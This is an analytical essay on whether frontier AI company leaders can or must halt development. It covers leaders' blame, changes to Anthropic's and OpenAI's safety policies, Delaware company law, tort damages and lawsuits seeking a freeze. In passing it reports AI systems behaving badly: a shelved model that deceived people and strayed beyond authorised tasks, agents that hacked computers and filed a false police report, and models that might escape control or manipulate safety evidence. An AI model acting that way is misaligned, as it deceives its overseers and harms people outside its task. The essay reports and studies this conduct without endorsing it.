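Leaders who expect a 25% chance of disaster may think the risk would be just as high if they halted, so continuing doesn't necessarily go against their own judgement. It does if they believe a halt would make people safer on balance, after counting the benefits.

If two companies each impose a 10% risk of extinction, the public is in equal danger from both and can object equally to both. But if one leader knows the risk and the other, after a careless look, thinks it is 0.1%, the leader who knows is more to blame, much as criminal law usually treats recklessness as worse than negligence. A leader who believes the risk is 10% when it is actually zero puts nobody in danger, yet is still willing to gamble with everyone's life, like a man who fires at someone with a gun he wrongly thinks is loaded. Acting against one's own estimate is therefore a serious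 fault in the leader, separate from any danger to the public.

A leader who sincerely thinks the risk is small is less to blame if that belief is reasonable. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent, and he thinks the standard of care should depend partly on how much is at stake. Executives who didn't foresee the exact failure are still to blame if they should have known that failures of that kind were probable. After the incidents of 2026, no head of a frontier company can reasonably claim never to have considered that a model might escape its restrictions. Leaders have a partial excuse if they study that evidence, listen to critics and still judge the risk to be small, but not if they avoid looking because acting on what they find might be expensive.

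A leader is to blame for imposing a danger he believes is grave, whether or not he discloses that belief. Doing so silently is worse, because the public also loses the warning. Amodei publishes alarming estimates, and it may seem unfair that this exposes him to more blame than a rival who never gives a number. If people blamed only the candid, leaders would learn to keep quiet. Sincerity matters much less in law, where the police can stop a drunk driver even if he honestly believes he is sober.

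## Have AI companies kept their promises to stop?

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions.

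OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and will help it instead. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival meets these conditions, so nobody else can invoke the clause. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Yet in June the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact.

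OpenAI has never acted on the clause. It could argue that the condition hasn't arisen, because a rival that leads by a few weeks on benchmarks isn't necessarily close to AGI.

### Promises about dangerous models

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability for the company's own models and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that this commitment covered development as well as release. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

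OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. The company would score each model's dangerous capabilities from "low" to "critical" after accounting for safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

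All three companies later qualified their promises to account for what competitors might do. Google DeepMind did so with its warning of February 2025. That April, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

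The same version of OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at critical capabilities, but the threshold is very high. A model that speeds up AI research counts as critical if it delivers a generation's worth of improvement five times as fast as in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. By then the company would already have developed several generations of models at that pace. The framework also counts a superhuman AI researcher as critical, which could trigger the halt sooner.

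Anthropic had added its own exception in a footnote in October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. Its basic rule was still not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

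Before 2026, Anthropic's compliance problems were mostly small. In a log of its policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one set of tests three days late and omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexibility.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and theft by a few employees added little to it. Even so, the standard did not bind Anthropic tightly, because the company could revise it about a week before having to meet it.

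On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the entire policy that set this threshold.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's models regardless of what other companies did, but the total risk depends on all of them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do frontier safety research. Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a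 lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

This is the replaceability argument with the added claim that the replacements would be worse. It may well be correct for a race among near-equals. But Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become a disadvantage and perhaps harmful. Its 2024 footnote already allowed for a reckless rival, so the rewrite wasn't needed for that case. The larger change is that Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could show that an exception applied, and now it may continue unless particular conditions for a delay are met.

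In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still thinks breaking the commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

Anthropic's new rule applies to what the company calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The usual summary, that Anthropic will stop only if it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is material, simplifies the rule.

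| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay development and deployment until its own safeguards are at least as good |
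| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that its safeguards are adequate | No specific duty to delay |

The usual summary leaves out Anthropic's duty to delay when all its competitors are careful. It also misstates the burden of proof when Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic would then have to show that the risk is contained, even if nobody had first shown that it is material. Still, the policy leaves open the case in the last row, which describes the race in late 2026, when OpenAI and Google were level with Anthropic or close behind.

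In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The policy in force since July goes slightly further. In it, the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require it, but doesn't promise to do so.

OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's policy could together produce a halt. If Anthropic came close to AGI first and OpenAI judged it safety-conscious, OpenAI would stop competing and help. If Google and the Chinese developers were also far behind, Anthropic would then have a clear lead, and its policy would oblige it to delay until it could show the risk was contained. Neither promise has much effect while the companies are about equally advanced, which is when competitive pressure is greatest.

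### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

The threshold for automated AI research is the one closest to the danger Hubinger fears most. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share sale prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two ways of reaching the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. Improvements multiply, so if a normal year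 makes training nine times more effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times more effective. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because it might not double the speed of progress.

Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects. It based its declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to the company's pace of research as well as to a single model.

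Counting expected progress makes sense for a warning system, because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind them is months old. Zinner notes that Anthropic warned in its first prospectus, on 26 October, that it might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened, and added a week later that this had already occurred.

Earlier evidence was already close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders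 can't check the November forecast in the same way, because Anthropic withheld its predictions for future models from METR's public assessment.

The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
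- Examine its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings.
- Get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try.
- Report on all this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Some of this work was under way before the declaration. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met its goal for testing safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

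Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. The developer should also have strong evidence that its models don't have dangerous goals, and should allow for the possibility that the models have manipulated that evidence. But Anthropic says of these standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

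The duties to delay probably didn't apply either. Anthropic had no clear evidence that OpenAI and Google would stay well behind, at least judging by public models. It also had little reason to be highly confident that all its close competitors could contain the risk, since its own head of alignment science knew of no plan for aligning a superintelligence. And if the declaration concerned only future models, it isn't certain that Anthropic had yet built one that counts as highly capable.

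The version in force until February would have been stricter. Under it, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that passed a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI development unless the required safeguards were in place. That policy might not have forced a halt in November, because Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready or decided that no existing model had passed the threshold. But Anthropic would have had to determine whether the policy required a halt before going further. Instead, it told investors that it was "evaluating the implications", and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as current.

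The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report on the Financial Times' coverage. Anthropic's prospectus gives that criticism some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that the company does not intend to limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators.

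In his November essay, Amodei calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily. He has also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but the company's policy contains no such rule.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have shown more restraint over individual releases. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risk, but OpenAI kept working on more capable models and described GPT-3 the following year.

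The stakes were higher in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack. Those organisations used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The danger was therefore real, at least from attackers who already knew of flaws to exploit.

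Anthropic made this decision itself, and its policy didn't clearly require it. The February policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but no separate one for hacking. Anthropic's best-known act of restraint thus came from a judgement about a particular model. This is some evidence for its claim that it will act cautiously without a rule, but it also suggests that its rules missed an important danger.

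Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he gives no figure in that passage.

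The restriction gave defenders a head start, which was probably its main benefit. Freely downloadable models are only months behind in hacking, so Anthropic couldn't have kept such abilities from attackers for long. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to repair software. It would be much less useful against a model that might escape its developer's control, because a few months of software repairs wouldn't make that model's goals safer.

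In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, gave this explanation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

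This is better evidence of restraint than GPT-2, because OpenAI had a nearly finished flagship, close competitors and test results that outsiders would probably never have seen. The delay also hurt OpenAI commercially, since Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5.2 before OpenAI had a replacement ready. But the harm was limited, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and its customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

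Several researchers welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how AI agents interact, thought it strange that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it great news but said that these decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. A useful check on GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be whether outsiders find less deception in situations OpenAI hadn't tested, rather than whether the model passes the tests its predecessor failed.

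Baronchelli would slow deployment while research continues, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did. This protects against dangers that start with customers, but not against the dangers of using a deceptive model inside the company. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield is more sceptical. He says that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see, and he wants governments to set enforceable limits.

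### Whether any company has stopped development

No frontier company is publicly known to have stopped developing more capable models on safety grounds. Anthropic, which follows its competitors closely, wrote in February 2026 that one developer pausing while others went ahead had "not yet arisen", which implies that it knew of no such case. It kept the sentence in July. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its next model appeared within two months.

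A few episodes come close to a halt. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, but used it for research and kept developing models. In April 2023, weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Altman told an MIT audience that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He didn't present this as a safety halt, and the company kept extending GPT-4. Companies may also have privately abandoned training runs because a model behaved badly. Such decisions could have made their products safer, but they couldn't reassure rivals or encourage others to stop unless they were announced.

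The promises seem to have had some value. Anthropic says its policy led it to build safeguards that would otherwise have lost out to commercial work, and the safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 support this. There is also no clear case in which a company admitted that its own rule required it to halt development and then carried on. But the companies write the rules, judge whether the conditions have been met, and can change both the rules and the conditions. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause less than nine months before declaring that AI was about to double the speed of its research. A promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it as the condition approaches, even if the company never technically breaks it.

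Delaying releases cost companies weeks or months of sales. Halting development would cost far more, and that cost is rising. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, or about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Without better models to sell, the company would struggle to pay that bill. Its past willingness to delay a product is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an open-ended halt.

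Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, will show more about what the remaining rules can do. The policy requires a report every three to six months, and Anthropic must explain in it whether it has crossed its thresholds and why the benefits justify the risks. If its case for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but can choose a majority of its directors.

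## Does company law allow or require directors to halt?

Company law could prevent a leader from halting a product or require them to halt it. Directors of an American company follow the company law of the state that chartered it, which for most frontier AI companies is Delaware.

### Who owes what to whom

The directors of a Delaware corporation make its largest decisions and supervise its officers, such as the chief executive. Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, but not to customers or the public. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own.

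A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sue, but judges usually apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors were informed, had no personal stake and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the judge upholds any decision with a rational business purpose, even if it lost the company a lot of money.

Directors can lose this protection by deciding carelessly. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had breached their duty of care by approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a short oral presentation and without reading the agreement. A board that wants to halt should therefore study the test results, estimate what stopping would cost and consider smaller steps first. Founders who halted would be hard to accuse of self-dealing, because they would usually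 lose more money than the shareholders suing them.

### Whether directors must maximise profit

People who say a company cannot stop often cite Dodge v. Ford, a Michigan case from 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that his company could build a huge plant, cut the price of its cars and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In the opinion, reprinted by Open Textbooks, the judges accepted occasional humanitarian spending, such as a hospital for employees, but not "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". They wrote that a corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

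The court's remark about profit may be a weaker objection to a halt for humanity's sake than it sounds. Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous, and the court's orders were modest. It made Ford Motor pay a dividend of about $19 million, which the company could easily afford, and refused to stop the new plant because judges are not business experts.

eBay v. Newmark (2010) is a better guide because it is a modern Delaware case. eBay owned 28.4% of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and started a competing site. Craigslist's two directors, who owned the rest, responded with measures that reduced eBay's stake and made its shares harder to sell. They defended one of these, a plan to deter anyone from buying more shares, as protection for craigslist's culture of public service. In his opinion, on the Delaware Courts website, Chancellor William Chandler rejected this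 defence. He wrote that directors of a for-profit company cannot use such a plan to protect a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

*eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, notes that the court cancelled the plan and a share issue but upheld a change to board elections. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for its free advertisements. He examined the plan more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors can use such plans to keep themselves in power. He wrote that, for ordinary decisions, courts will not question a rational judgement that helping other people ultimately helps shareholders.

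Directors can refuse to sell something profitable. In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a shareholder sued because the Chicago Cubs wouldn't install lights for night games, as every other major-league team had. The club's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about night games' effect on the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the suit, reasoning that a declining neighbourhood could eventually hurt the club too.

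An AI company's directors could defend a halt more easily than that by arguing that a dangerous model might expose the company to enormous lawsuits, provoke the government into shutting it down or destroy customers' trust. Those fears are rational after the incidents of 2026.

The fact that shareholders would die in an extinction too is probably a weak legal argument for halting. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the damage their company does to the wider economy, because most shareholders also own many other companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors of an ordinary corporation should promote the value of that corporation. A shareholder's interest in staying alive seems even further from what directors' duty protects, though no court has ruled on extinction.

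### How large a halt the directors could defend

Suppose the directors think that releasing a model now carries a 5% chance of an incident that ruins the company, and that six months of safety work would cut that to 2%. If the delay costs 2% of the company's value, shareholders gain from waiting. Ending frontier development might cost half the company's value, so shareholders would gain only if it cut the chance of ruin by 50 percentage points. Judges wouldn't redo these calculations, but they would look for some connection between the halt and the company's interests.

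| Step | Do shareholders have to vote? | Legal position in an ordinary Delaware corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | No | Very safe |
| Stopping a training run | No | Safe if the directors studied the reasons |
| Ending frontier development but selling existing models | Usually not | Defensible as protection from ruin, but open to challenge if the stated aim is only to help humanity |
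| Selling nearly all the assets or dissolving the company | Yes, and a majority of the voting power must agree | Lawful with that vote, though the board can't do it alone |

The profit argument is plainly wrong about delaying a release, but it has some merit when a company would permanently give up its main business. How leaders explain the decision also matters. Chandler found that craigslist's directors had acted on their personal preferences and resentment of eBay. A chief executive who said he was halting only to avoid personal guilt would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one whose board had concluded, on evidence, that continuing might destroy the company.

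The business judgment rule protects directors from their shareholders, but it doesn't release the company from its contracts. If Anthropic halted and no longer needed the chips, it could still owe much of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend on computing power. If it became insolvent, its creditors could sue the directors on the company's behalf. A board that thinks it may have to halt should negotiate contracts it can cancel. This would probably do more to keep a halt possible than any change to the directors' duties.

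### What changes in a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

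| Company | Form | State |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation since October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation | Delaware |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Ordinary corporation | Texas |

The entries for Alphabet and Meta follow their annual reports for 2025. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, before SpaceX took over xAI. SpaceX itself moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since written the business judgment rule into its statutes and allowed many companies to bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. Musk would therefore have at least as much legal freedom to halt as the other leaders.

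The public benefit form matters most when a halt is too large for directors to justify as good for the company's own value. Anthropic's directors could openly say that ending frontier development would hurt shareholders but protect everyone else. If a shareholder objected that this abandoned the company's purpose, the directors could reply that the purpose is to develop AI responsibly, and that the company could keep maintaining its old models without building new ones. Closing Anthropic would be harder to reconcile with that purpose.

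The same law does little to compel a halt. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders because of the company's public purpose or because its conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the required stake would be $40 billion. Listing its shares would cut that to $2 million, which a wealthy campaigner or a few charities together could afford.

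They would still probably lose. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. That standard would protect both a board that halted because the danger was grave and one that continued because it expected more reckless rivals to take over, so a judge would not have to decide which was right. The statute says directors "shall" balance these interests, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Delaware law "expressly permits" them to, which is closer to how the law works in practice.

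OpenAI's directors have a stronger duty. Delaware's attorney general agreed to the company's restructuring in October 2025 on the condition that directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This makes a safety halt easier to defend at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It also gives a public official, who doesn't need to own shares to act, a reason to question a decision to continue. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that this requires building AGI first.

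### Whether investors would let a halt last

The law may allow directors to halt a product, but investors may then reverse the decision. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, studies companies that give people the power to put a mission ahead of investors (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

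Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can hurt investors and defeat their own mission. They prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors can remove Anthropic's guardians, which should make the guardians more cautious. That is a drawback for someone who wants a halt to be possible, because guardians who expect investors to remove them may never attempt one.

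The paper can draw on only three companies, and the ice-cream case may exaggerate the cost to investors. Gioino notes that Unilever lost more than a fifth of its market value over the following six months, but by then investors were also reacting to its unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. Still, investors in a halted AI company would have far more at stake than Unilever's investors did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, also warns that commercial pressure can pull AI companies away from their social purposes even when their legal structures are meant to protect those purposes.

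### Whether directors can ignore warnings

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to watch over the company. In the Caremark case (1996), a health-care company had paid about $250 million after employees allegedly bribed doctors to refer patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Later rulings added that directors must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these suits because they have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that the system was poor.

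Two disasters made such suits more credible. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries gave people listeria, a bacterial infection, and three died. Blue Bell sold only food, but its board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the company.

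Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a suit to proceed alleging that Boeing's board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Because a suit of this kind compensates the company, none of the money went to the passengers' families, who had to bring their own claims.

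In a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held in 2023 that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers are mainly responsible for their own areas and must report serious warnings upwards, while a chief executive is responsible for the whole company. An AI company's safety chief therefore could not lawfully hide an alarming test result, and a chief executive who deliberately avoided learning of it could not plead ignorance.

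Control of its models is surely mission critical to a frontier company. A board that had no way of learning about escapes, or did nothing after the first one, would look rather like Boeing's board. But the duty only requires directors to pay attention and respond in good faith. A board that received regular reports, questioned its researchers and added monitoring would normally satisfy it, even if it then went ahead despite a 10% risk of catastrophe.

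Directors can't knowingly let a company break the law, even if it would be profitable. But in a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to recognise a business risk. Training a dangerous model is legal in the United States, so deciding to do it looks more like taking a business risk than like breaking the law.

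SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A board that knowingly let its company ignore the framework would be allowing it to break the law. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Legislators could greatly strengthen directors' duty of oversight by requiring a halt at a stated level of danger, since directors who continued past that level would be knowingly breaking the law.

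### Damages that nobody could collect

Tort law lets people sue a company that injures them, whether or not they own shares. The prospect of paying damages encourages companies to take care, but it stops working when the harm is large enough. No one could sue after human extinction, and even in a disaster that most people survived, the victims could not recover more than the company and its insurers had. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed 10 million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion, fifty times the value of a $2 trillion company. The $98 trillion beyond the company's value would give it no further financial reason to be careful.

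Insurers may be unable to fill that gap. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that the entire insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against the frontier companies.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable risk the company had taken. This would give companies a reason to avoid near misses. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. The damage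 to Hugging Face was small, so even nine times the compensation wouldn't deter a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Legislatures would probably have to authorise larger awards.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Courts can also order people to stop an activity before it causes further harm. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court for such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

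They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an order against unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
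- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants themselves. They quote Altman, Amodei and Musk on the danger, along with a Google DeepMind paper warning of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong". They also describe incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent Philadelphia's police a false report.

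The nonprofits must first show that they have the right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they meet this requirement because the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. This argument is reasonable in California, whose Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

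A complete freeze would be much harder to win. No statute forbids building AGI, so the plaintiffs depend heavily on nuisance law. Judges have usually required future harm to be highly probable before they stop an activity as a nuisance, and a 10% risk falls well short of that. The leaders' statements show they knew of the danger, but most are too vague to prove how likely it is. A judge may also decide that Congress or the state legislature should settle so large a question.

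The plaintiffs could point to Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical-waste site before it had injured anyone. The court thought serious harm was highly probable, but one judge, Howard Ryan, added that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. California's courts don't have to follow Ryan's view, but it would be easiest to defend when the possible harm is extinction.

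The claims about hacking and escapes look stronger than those about AGI, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the incidents have happened. A court could grant a narrower order, such as one barring companies from running powerful agents without tested containment. The full freeze would bind all five American competitors but not Chinese developers.

As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no response from any defendant and no reported ruling. For now, the suit adds pressure but does not legally require any company to stop.

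Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September its attorney general asked a court to bar the company and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida made the request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This is the closest any frontier company has come to announcing a halt in development. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so the pause was either short or didn't cover that model.

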